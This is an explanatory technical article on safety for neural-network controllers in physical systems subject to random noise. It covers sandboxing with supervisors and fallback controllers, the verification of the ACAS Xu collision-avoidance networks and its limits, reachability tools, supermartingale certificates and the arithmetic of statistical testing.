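# Sandboxing unverified learned controllers in physical systems subject to random noise

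## Learned controllers, physical plants and random disturbances

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software controls through sensors and actuators, such as a heated building, a car with automatic braking or a drone. The software that chooses the commands is called the controller. Engineers have long written controllers by hand, as formulas or rules that they can analyse on paper. For harder tasks, they now also train neural networks, which learn from data or by trial and error what command to give in each situation. A trained network may control a machine very well, but usually nobody has proved that it will keep the machine safe.

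Sandboxing is a way to use a learned controller without proof that it is safe. A layer of trusted software sits between the controller and the machine and checks every command. If a command would make an accident too likely, the layer sends a safer one instead. Some risk is usually unavoidable because gusts, bumps and other random disturbances act on real machines, so the layer limits the probability of an accident rather than trying to rule one out.

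### The control loop

A heated room has all the parts. The room is the plant, which is the engineer's word for the physical process under control. Its temperature is the state, the thermometer is the sensor, and the setting of the heater is the command. Every few minutes the controller reads the temperature and picks a setting, the room warms or cools, and the thermometer supplies a new reading for the next round. Engineers number the rounds k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write the plant as

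x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

Here x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is the command, w(k) is the random disturbance during the step (someone opens a door, a cloud covers the sun), and f is the rule that determines the next state from these three. The state can be a single number for a room, but it has to include at least a position and a speed for a vehicle. The usual assumption is that the values of w(k) at different steps are independent draws from one distribution, so the disturbance at one step does not help predict the next. This is an idealisation, since a cloud that covers the sun tends to stay there for a while.

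If the disturbances at different time steps are independent, the next state depends on the past only through the present state and command. This is the Markov property, and *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) builds it into its model of the plant. It lets an engineer work out the future risk from the plant's current state, without its history. The property can fail if the state leaves something out. For example, walls store heat, so a room that has just cooled to 20 °C behaves differently from one that has just warmed to 20 °C. Adding the temperature of the walls to the state x(k) fixes this.

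Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2019), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a room that is simple enough for hand calculation. It is −1 °C outside, the heater is at 50 °C, a step lasts nine minutes, and u(k) runs from 0 (off) to 0.6 (full heat). With their constants filled in, the plant is

x(k+1) = (0.978 − 0.05u(k)) x(k) + 2.5u(k) − 0.022 + w(k)

where w(k) follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. From 20 °C with the heater off, the room drops to 19.54 °C on average in one step. A setting of about 0.31 holds it at 20 °C on average.

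### What "unverified" means

Learned controllers are useful for tasks harder than heating a room, such as making a drone follow a moving vehicle, where the controller must do more than keep the drone safe and a good formula for the rest may be hard to write. In *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games*, Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2022) report a growing demand for such controllers, which they describe as "potentially high performance", and they include black-box software from outside suppliers among them. They also point out that a failure in a car or drone can be catastrophic.

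An unverified controller is one that nobody has proved safe in the loop, though it may in fact be excellent. Bak, Manamcheri and colleagues (2011), in *Sandboxing controllers for cyber-physical systems*, give some ordinary reasons why the proof may be missing: outsourced development, cost, software written without a formal model, and models too large to verify in practice. Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo make a more pessimistic assumption. They assume that nobody knows what the controller will do in a given state until the plant reaches that state, and that the controller may respond differently to the same state at another time. They note that if its behaviour were predictable, engineers might be able to verify it and do without the sandbox.

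Verification can refer to the controller alone or to the whole loop. A proof that a network orders full heat whenever the thermometer shows 19.2 °C or less covers only the controller, since it establishes which readings produce which commands. Whether the room stays above 19 °C depends on the whole loop, including the heater. In the model above, full heat at 19.2 °C leaves a chance of about 3 in 10,000 that the room is below 19 °C one step later. With a heater one third as strong, that chance rises to about 38%, even though the proof about the network remains valid.

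A proof about the whole loop has to include the plant, the disturbance and the accuracy of the sensor. A sandbox lets engineers attempt such a proof without knowing anything about the learned controller's internals, because every command must pass through the trusted layer before it reaches the plant. The proof depends on the trusted layer and the model of the plant, so if the model is wrong, the guarantee may be wrong too.

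### Safe sets, horizons and budgets

The safe set contains the states in which the plant must remain. For the room, Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo choose the temperatures from 19 to 21 °C. The horizon, H, is the number of steps for which a guarantee holds. The violation probability is the probability that the plant breaks the safety rule at least once within the horizon, so a single brief excursion counts as a failure even if the room recovers at the next step. The violation budget, η, is the largest violation probability that the designer will tolerate. The requirement on the loop is then

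P(the plant leaves the safe set at some step up to H) ≤ η

For the room the budget is 1% and the horizon is 40 steps, or six hours.

Neither number means much without the other, because small risks add up. Take a plant that has a risk of 0.0001 of leaving the safe set at each step, provided that it has stayed inside so far. Its chance of surviving one step is 0.9999, and its chance of surviving 600 steps is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 600 times, which is about 0.942. The violation probability is the remainder:

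1 − (1 − 0.0001)^600 ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 600 steps in one minute. After an hour at the same risk per step, the violation probability is about 97%. By the same formula, keeping that probability to 1% over 600 steps requires a risk of at most about 1 in 60,000 per step.

In a real plant the risk changes from step to step, since a room at 19.1 °C is in more danger than a room at 20 °C. The formula still gives an upper bound. If the risk per step is at most 0.0001 in every safe state, the probability of a violation over 600 steps is at most 5.8%. Zhong and colleagues therefore set the horizon for their room to the longest one over which their trusted controller, acting alone, would meet the budget from every safe state in their model.

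### Noise with and without a limit

No controller can reduce the probability of a violation to zero under Gaussian noise, because Gaussian disturbances have no maximum size. Even when the heater setting aims the room at exactly 20 °C, a disturbance of more than one degree in either direction will carry it out of the safe set. One degree is five standard deviations, and the chance of exceeding it is about 6 in 10 million per step. No command achieves a lower risk, from any temperature. Because the risk recurs at every step, a room whose controller could aim at exactly 20 °C every time would have an even chance of leaving the safe set within about 21 years, and over an unlimited period it would leave with certainty. A guarantee under Gaussian noise therefore has to include a time horizon and a probability.

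A bounded disturbance is assumed never to exceed a known size, which allows a much stronger guarantee. Suppose that w(k) never exceeds 0.4 °C in either direction. At 19 °C, full heat brings the room to 19.49 °C before the disturbance acts, and at 21 °C, switching the heater off brings it to 20.52 °C. A disturbance of 0.4 °C cannot push the room out of the safe set in either case, and the temperatures in between are easier to handle. A controller can therefore keep this room in the safe set for ever, with certainty. According to Zhong and colleagues, earlier methods for sandboxing controllers all applied to plants without randomness, which had at most bounded disturbances.

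The bound is hard to know. If the noise is really Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, it exceeds 0.4 °C in roughly one step out of 22, and the guarantee does not hold in those steps. The engineer can assume a wider bound, such as 1 °C, which the noise almost never exceeds. But then no heater setting at 19 °C is certain to keep the room within the safe range, so the proof fails. The Gaussian model is not literally true either, because no real draught is infinitely strong. The choice between the two models depends on whether anyone knows a reliable limit on the disturbance that is small enough to be useful.

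### From computer security to physical machines

The word "sandbox" comes from computer security. *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, a review in PeerJ Computer Science, finds it in print by 1990 and credits Robert Wahbe with popularizing it. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993), Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues wanted a large program such as a database to be able to run add-on code from other suppliers without letting bugs in that code corrupt everything else. They gave the distrusted code its own segment of memory and inserted two instructions before each write or jump whose target they could not check in advance. These instructions overwrite the leading part of the target address with that of the segment. A stray write then lands inside the segment and damages only the code that made it. The extra instructions added about 4% to running time on their benchmarks.

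Wahbe and his co-authors could contain add-on code without understanding it. The review singles out this advantage, since engineers can examine a fairly simple sandbox instead of a hopelessly complex component. The same advantage applies to a neural network that controls a machine. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed the idea from computer security, and describe a design in which the untrusted controller can reach the plant only through a "tightly-monitored interface".

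Confining code to its own memory does not, however, keep a room warm. The command "heater off" is a legal value in memory, but its effect depends on the state of the plant. Switching the heater off at 20.5 °C carries a risk of less than one in a million that the room leaves the safe set in the next step. At 20 °C the risk is about 0.4%, and at 19.2 °C it is 89%. A sandbox for a controller has to predict these effects, so, unlike the sandbox Wahbe and his co-authors built, it needs a model of the plant.

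Unlike a misbehaving program, which an operating system can often stop and leave stopped, a physical system keeps changing after the sandbox rejects a command. A room goes on cooling, and a drone goes on falling. A sandbox for a physical machine therefore has two parts: a supervisor, which accepts or rejects each command, and a fallback controller, which supplies a trusted command after a rejection. The older Simplex architecture also keeps a trusted controller in reserve, while the supervisors in the papers by Zhong and co-authors decide whether to accept a command by estimating the violation probability.

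### Two aims in conflict

The designer of a sandbox wants the loop to respect the violation budget and also wants a high acceptance rate, which is the share of the unverified controller's commands that the supervisor lets through. Either aim is easy to meet alone. Accepting every command maximizes the acceptance rate but provides no safety guarantee. If the supervisor rejects every command, the fallback controller stays in charge and the plant is as safe as the designer can make it, but the fallback controller handles only safety and will not follow a vehicle or save fuel.

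Between these extremes, each risky command that the supervisor accepts uses up part of the budget. Suppose the learned controller sends "heater off" at 20 °C to save energy. Accepting this command uses more than a third of the 1% risk that the designer allowed for six hours. It also leaves the room at about 19.5 °C, where a second "heater off" would carry a risk of about one in three. Zhong and colleagues therefore use the budget to set the trade-off between function and safety. A larger budget lets more commands through and permits more accidents.

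The severity of the conflict depends on both the controller and the supervisor. If the learned controller's commands are nearly always as safe as the fallback controller's, the supervisor will seldom reject them, and the designer may achieve both aims with little compromise. A supervisor that overestimates the risk, because its model is crude or its calculation cautious, will reject harmless commands. A more accurate estimate can then raise the acceptance rate without increasing the budget. The acceptance rate is only a rough guide to usefulness because it counts every command equally, and a few rejections at the wrong moments could spoil a task even if the supervisor accepted nearly every other command.

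## Aircraft collision avoidance: what was proved about a neural network, and what was not

Researchers who try to prove learned controllers safe, rather than sandbox them, have focused much of their work on ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft. Its developers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB. The table's size raised concern about the memory of certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 MB. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of an early prototype of these networks.

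The system uses seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, the two speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. The designers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six layers of 50 units each, 300 in all, between its inputs and outputs. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system advises the option with the lowest score.

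One property is that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Here the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead and on a nearly opposite heading, and both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more. Katz and his co-authors proved this for all 42 networks they tried it on. The proof covers every combination of inputs in those ranges, which no finite number of test runs could do.

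### How a solver splits a network into cases

Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit is active if its sum is positive and inactive if it is negative. If the active units were known, the network would reduce to linear formulas. A solver could then look for an input that breaks the property by linear programming, a standard and fast way to solve linear equations and inequalities. Since the active units are not known, the solver can try both possibilities for each unit. That makes 2^n cases for n units, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

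A network with two units is small enough to check by hand. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the property is that the output y never exceeds 1.5. A solver looks for a counterexample, an input for which y is greater than 1.5. It can first try a rough estimate. Each unit's output is at most 1, so y is at most 2, which is too weak to prove the property. The estimate is loose because it treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same x and cannot reach 1 together. The solver then splits the problem into cases:

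| First unit | Second unit | Possible inputs | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| active | active | only 0 | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is at most 1 in every case, so the property holds. If the property were that y never exceeds 0.5, x = 0.8 in the first case would be a counterexample.

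A good solver would not need all four cases here. Once it assumes that the first unit is active, x cannot be negative, so the second unit must output zero and no further split is needed. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, relies heavily on such deductions. It extends the simplex method for linear programming (unrelated to the Simplex architecture for controllers). It starts from trial values that may break the ReLU rule at some units, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after five repairs have failed to settle it. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units often fixed the state of all the others.

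### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

The same paper contains a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem belongs to the class NP because a counterexample, once found, is easy to check by running the network on it. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in that class, and the proof shows this by turning a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which names three true-or-false variables or their negations. The question is whether some choice of values makes at least one item true in every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate a clause with items q₁, q₂ and q₃:

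1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

For each clause, the network computes 1 if any item is true and 0 if none is. It adds up these results, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the total equal the number of clauses.

A real network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the construction has to exclude. The paper adds extra units to do this, but they do not work as printed, since an input of 0.5 passes their test. The conclusion still stands, because the error is easily fixed by requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal zero, which only x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy.

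A solver that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, any given solver will be slow in the worst case, but it need not be slow on a particular network, or even a typical one. Nobody designed the ACAS Xu networks to encode logic puzzles, and Reluplex never nested anywhere near 300 splits on them.

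Useful networks can still be hard to verify. Reluplex needed about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It also could not determine whether one network would ever advise a strong turn when the vertical separation was large. On eight simpler problems with a limit of four hours each, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

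### Progress since 2017

Solvers have since become far faster. At VNN-COMP, a yearly competition, the organisers run tools from different teams on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, made from the ten properties in the Reluplex paper. Each tool had 116 seconds per question. Three of the 13 tools answered all 186, including the question about strong turns that Reluplex could not finish. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. Part of the gain comes from hardware, since all three ran on graphics processors.

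The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes upper and lower bounds on each unit's output that are much tighter than the rough estimate above, and splits cases only where the bounds are too loose. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, or 94%. But the problem is still hard. α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 questions about image classifiers, which one of the organisers had selected to include many difficult ones, and no other tool settled more.

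Solvers can give wrong answers. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. Most of these errors came from a single unfinished tool. Vibecheck, the second-place tool, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. The count can miss errors because a false claim that a property holds is normally discovered only when another tool finds a counterexample. The competition therefore also includes networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, using a construction inspired by the one in the hardness proof.

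### From correct advice to a safe flight

As with the room heater, even a correct proof about the controller may be little help in predicting whether an accident will happen. For example, the property about the intruder directly ahead covers aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet. If both are at the same altitude, they will still pass within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision. Advising a turn is correct, but the advice would have to come earlier to keep the aircraft apart.

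Whether the earlier advice is good enough depends on the whole loop, in which the network gives new advice every second and the aircraft moves in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this loop by working backwards from collisions. They divided all near mid-air collisions into about 1.27 million small groups by the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advice, and whether the vertical separation was shrinking. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, ran the networks on those states, and kept only the states in which a network would have given the required advice. They repeated this second by second, tracing possible paths back from each group. If no path can be traced back any further, the collisions in that group cannot happen. If a path reaches a state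 in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active, it describes a complete flight that ends in a collision.

There are infinitely many earlier states, so Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. One run of the network then covers a whole cell of the grid, and the method does not depend on the network's size or type. Rounding the inputs changes the controller slightly, so when they found a collision, they replayed the flight with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft missed each other, they made the grid finer and tried again.

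Bak and Tran found real counterexamples, usually in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft is flying slowly when a fast intruder comes into range. The network commands a turn at once, but the aircraft cannot get out of the way in time. In a more worrying one, the intruder approaches from behind, and the network turns the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it was already moving away from it. In a third, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input is the cause.

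All of these collisions happen under favourable assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. No random disturbance acts on either aircraft, though one does act on the pendulum in the next section. These assumptions make the counterexamples stronger, because sensor error and pilot delay cannot explain them.

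The same assumptions weaken any proof of safety. Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. They found a collision with the original networks at 964 feet per second, below that range. The proof covers only the networks with rounding, not the original ones. It also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 500-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

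Random simulation would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude and found about 17 collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, there were about seven collisions across 150 million encounters, so a single batch would usually have contained none.

These low rates also support a less harsh judgment of the networks, because collision-avoidance systems are usually judged by how much they reduce the number of collisions, and a system can do that well while failing in rare cases. No system could always escape a faster intruder that was trying to hit it. The counterexamples show that the proofs about individual networks did not rule out collisions, including one that the system itself causes, but they do not show that aircraft would be safer without the networks.

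### Rounding errors in verified networks

Another weakness of proofs about networks is that they usually assume exact arithmetic, while a real computer rounds the result of almost every operation. Most solvers round their calculations too. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit these rounding errors. They used two image classifiers and MIPVerify, a solver that checks whether any small change to an image could alter the network's answer. They dimmed an image until it only just passed the solver's check. Then they used the solver to find the most dangerous change within the permitted limits, and adjusted the result in tiny random steps until the network, running on ordinary software, gave a different answer.

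Jia and Rinard succeeded in 82 of 320 attempts, trying 64 images with each of five ways of carrying out the same calculation. One faster but less accurate way accounted for 32 of the successes. They deliberately chose images at the very edge of what the solver would accept, so the success rate does not indicate how often verified networks fail in ordinary use. They did not test the ACAS Xu networks, but Katz and colleagues had already conceded that rounding meant Reluplex could not guarantee its results. They used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and they monitored the accumulated error.

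Jia and Rinard argue that adding a safety margin by guesswork, for example by verifying a slightly larger range of inputs than necessary, guarantees nothing, because some networks magnify small errors. A solver can instead round every bound in the cautious direction. The proof then holds, but only for a particular way of running the network, so a new chip or software library may invalidate it.

The organisers of VNN-COMP still face this problem. In 2026 they let a counterexample overturn another tool's proof only if running the network on their reference software showed that it violated the property exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in very close cases can depend on the software.

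### What network verification is good for

The ACAS Xu work also exposed faults. One property was that if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should advise either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues found an input for which the network gave neither advisory and disagreed with the original table. Signs of the same fault had appeared in simulations, and the counterexample confirmed it, so the developers could plan to retrain the network.

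Some counterexamples are harmless. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed for 35 of the 36 networks, but on reflection the failure was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The solver can show that a network violates a property, but an engineer has to decide which of them to change.

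Proofs about small regions of the input space can be useful on their own. For some inputs, Katz and his co-authors proved that no small change in the measurements would alter the network's advice. This helps an engineer who has to rely on imperfect sensors, but it does not show whether the advice is good.

Solvers for single networks can sometimes also prove safety for a whole loop. One VNN-COMP benchmark combines a model of the plant, its controller and a safety certificate in a single network. The certificate defines a set of states, and the solver must prove that every state in the set is safe and that the loop never leaves it. In 2026, three tools settled all 12 questions, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The plants have only two to six state variables.

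## An inverted pendulum under noise: verifying or testing the whole control loop

An inverted pendulum is a rod that pivots at its lower end and falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Researchers often test controllers on it because it is unstable but has only two state variables, the rod's angle from the vertical and how fast that angle changes. A neural network reads both values many times a second and sets the motor's torque. Vibration or draughts disturb the rod at every step, and an engineer has to prove that it will stay up despite this noise.

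The arithmetic is easier to follow with a toy pendulum that has the angle as its only state variable. Let x(k) be the angle in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees), and suppose that it grows by 10% per step if the motor does nothing. Suppose also that the network has learned to push back with a command of −0.6 times the angle:

x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with u(k) = −0.6x(k)

Substituting the command gives x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), so without the noise w(k), the angle would halve at every step. The pendulum starts within 0.1 radians of upright and is unsafe if the angle reaches 0.5 radians on either side.

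### Enclosing every possible state

In reachability analysis, a tool takes the set of all possible initial states and computes a set that contains every state the loop could reach one step later, then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for the number of steps computed. The exact set usually has a complicated shape, so the tool replaces it with a simpler and slightly larger one, called an enclosure. The extra states carry over into the next calculation, so the error can grow from step to step.

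The toy pendulum shows how fast this can happen, even without noise. A crude tool first computes that the angle lies within ±0.1 and the command within ±0.06. It then combines the two ranges to bound the next angle within 0.11 + 0.06 = 0.17 of upright, although the angle really lies within 0.05. As in the rough estimate for the two-unit network, the error comes from treating the angle and the command as independent. The enclosure grows by a factor of 1.7 per step. At the fourth step it reaches 0.84 radians and includes a fallen pendulum, while the real angle is below 0.007.

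Better tools keep track of the dependence. CROWN-Reach, for example, describes the plant's motion with polynomials and bounds the network's output by linear functions of the same variables, so much of the error cancels when it combines the two. Tools can also reduce the error by splitting the starting set into small boxes and analysing each one separately. But halving a box's width in every direction produces 4 boxes for a pendulum with two state variables and 4,096 for a plant with twelve.

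### What current tools can prove without noise

Developers of such tools compare them every year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 plants with neural-network controllers. One plant is a pendulum that starts 57 to 67 degrees from upright, and its network sets the torque every 0.05 seconds. The tools had to prove that the angle stays between 0 and 57 degrees from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. Three proved this in about four seconds or less.

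The fourth tool, immrax, found a violation. It can only analyse networks that act continuously, and when the same network acts continuously, it brings the rod down too slowly from one corner of the starting set. Whether the loop passes verification therefore depends on how often the network acts.

Other plants were harder. This table gives the time that each of the other three tools needed for a proof.

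| Plant | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 227 s, smaller starting set | no proof | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Docking spacecraft | 4 | 40 s | no proof | no proof | no proof |

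The number of state variables does not explain these results. The pole on a cart has a third as many variables as the quadrotor, but its network acts every 0.02 seconds, so the tool has to compute 500 rounds instead of 50. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high frequency makes the enclosures too loose. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the range of each starting variable to 40% of the original, which leaves less than 3% of the starting set by volume. For the spacecraft, simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time". The safety rule contributes to the problem because it sets a speed limit that changes with the distance to the other craft.

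The networks in the competition are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The tools could solve nearly the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. How a network is trained may matter as much as better tools. For a robot that drives around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states at once. This helps only if the engineer who wants the proof also controls the training.

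### Noise without a limit

None of the 12 plants has random noise. One has an error term, but it never exceeds 0.0001. With Gaussian noise, any angle is possible after a single step, so an enclosure of every possible state covers the whole range of angles and proves nothing.

The usual remedy is to assume a bound on the noise. Suppose the noise on the toy pendulum has a standard deviation of 0.05 radians, and the engineer assumes it never exceeds 0.25, or five standard deviations. Even an exact tool must then add 0.25 to the enclosure at every step. Starting from 0.1, the largest possible angle becomes 0.3, then 0.4, then 0.45, and approaches 0.5 without ever reaching it. The pendulum is therefore safe as long as the assumption holds. As with the heated room, noise beyond five standard deviations has a probability of about 6 in 10 million per step, so the violation probability over 600 steps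 is at most about 0.034%.

A wider cut-off would not help much. With a cut-off at six standard deviations, the noise would exceed it in only about one 600-step run in a million, but the enclosure passes 0.5 at the third step and the proof fails. The enclosure includes cases in which the noise pushes with its maximum allowed strength in the same direction at every step. Such cases are so rare that they hardly affect the real risk, but reachability analysis does not account for their probability.

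### Bounding the risk with an average

A supermartingale certificate uses the probabilities of the noise. It is a function V that gives each state a nonnegative number, low near upright and high where the pendulum is unsafe. From each state, the average value of V one step later must be no higher than its current value. A sequence of random values with this property is called a supermartingale.

Suppose that V is at least λ in every unsafe state. To bound the probability of reaching one, follow V along a run and freeze its value the first time it reaches λ. Let M(k) be the result after k steps. V does not rise on average, and freezing it cannot make it rise, so

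E[M(k)] ≤ V(x(0))

where E stands for the average over all possible runs. In the runs that have reached λ, M(k) is at least λ. In the others it is at least zero. Therefore

E[M(k)] ≥ λ × P(V has reached λ by step k)

Putting the two lines together gives

P(the pendulum becomes unsafe by step k) ≤ V(x(0)) / λ

If V is 1 at the start and at least 20 in every unsafe state, the violation probability is at most 5%. This bound does not depend on the number of steps, so it holds however long the system runs.

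The toy pendulum cannot have such a guarantee, because Gaussian noise will eventually knock it over. The condition already fails at the upright position, where V is lowest and any disturbance raises it. The engineer can instead let V rise by a small amount c per step on average. The same argument then gives a bound for a horizon of H steps:

P(the pendulum becomes unsafe within H steps) ≤ (V(x(0)) + cH) / λ

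The bound depends heavily on the choice of V. The simplest candidate, V = x², has an average of 0.25x² + 0.0025 after one step, so c is 0.0025. V is at most 0.01 at the start and at least 0.25 in the unsafe states. The bound is therefore 0.04 + 0.01H, which reaches 100% after 96 steps and is then useless. A steeper function, V = exp(100x²), rises on average by at most about 0.41 per step and is at least 72 billion in the unsafe states. Over 600 steps, it bounds the violation probability by about 3.5 in a billion. Cutting off the noise gave a bound of 0.034% for the same pendulum.

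### Training a network to be the certificate

Nobody can write down a good V by hand for most real networks, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as V. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues did this in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) for a pendulum with random noise on both state variables. The noise was triangular, which is bounded. The controller was a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained by trial and error.

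Their method alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains V to fall on average at a finite number of states. The verifier checks whether V really does so everywhere, and returns the states where it does not for the next round of training. It cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks the points of a grid and demands a safety margin at each one. If no state is further than τ from a grid point, a sufficient margin is τK, with

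K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1)

Here L_V, L_f and L_π are upper limits on how much V, the plant and the controller change per unit change in their inputs. The present value of V differs by at most τL_V between a grid point and a nearby state. The next state differs by at most τL_f(L_π + 1), which changes the next value of V by at most L_V times as much. These two limits on the change in V add up to τK. To bound the average of V over the noise, the verifier divides the range of the noise into cells, finds an upper limit for V in each cell and adds these limits, weighted by the probability of each cell.

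The method took 176 seconds for the pendulum and 559 seconds for another plant with two state variables. It proved that the pendulum will, with probability 1, enter a small region around the upright position. The proof also bounds the average number of steps this takes. If V falls by at least ε per step on average and cannot go below zero, that number is at most V(x(0))/ε.

This is weaker than it may sound, because Lechner and colleagues assumed without proof that the noise cannot push the pendulum back out of the small region. Their model also keeps the state inside a bounded region from the start, so the proof involves no unsafe states and gives no probability of a violation.

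Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added the unsafe states. To show that, with probability at least p, the plant reaches its target without an accident, they require V to be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state. By the bound above, the probability of an accident is then at most 1 − p. V must also fall by a fixed amount per step on average until the plant reaches the target, which rules out wandering for ever.

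Within three hours, the method could certify a probability of 92.1% for the noisy pendulum, 93.3% for a second plant and 90.4% for an agent that has to pass two obstacles. Training a stability certificate first and considering the unsafe states only afterwards gave 47.9% for the pendulum. The 92.1% result still leaves a possible failure rate of 7.9%, well above the 1% budget for the heated room. The real rate may be much lower, since these figures are only what the method could prove. They also cover only the time until the pendulum reaches its target, so an engineer would need a further argument for the time after.

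The method also worked better when it could change the controller. In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues started with three briefly trained controllers. When they kept the controllers fixed and trained only V, they could not certify any of them. When they adjusted the controllers as well, they certified two, at 96.7% and 80.9%. Some of the original controllers may have been unsafe, in which case no method could have certified them. Still, an engineer who buys a controller as a black box cannot adjust it, and cannot calculate L_π without access to the network.

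*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) applies certificates to ω-regular rules, such as a requirement that the pendulum return to upright again and again. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers checking certificates while the system is running.

### Counting test runs

An engineer who cannot prove that the loop is safe can test it instead. Suppose that each test run lasts for the whole horizon, and that the violation probability is p. The chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this falls to 5% when

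n ≈ 3/p

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After that many runs without a failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below p. This means that a controller with a violation probability of p or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every run.

For p = 0.05%, the engineer needs about 6,000 runs without a failure. At 30 seconds each, they take 50 hours, which is tedious but possible for a pendulum in a laboratory. A single failure raises the requirement to about 9,500 runs. For p = one in a billion, the engineer needs three billion runs without a failure, which would take about 2,850 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that statistical testing would take far too long to establish the extremely low failure rates that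 life-critical software requires.

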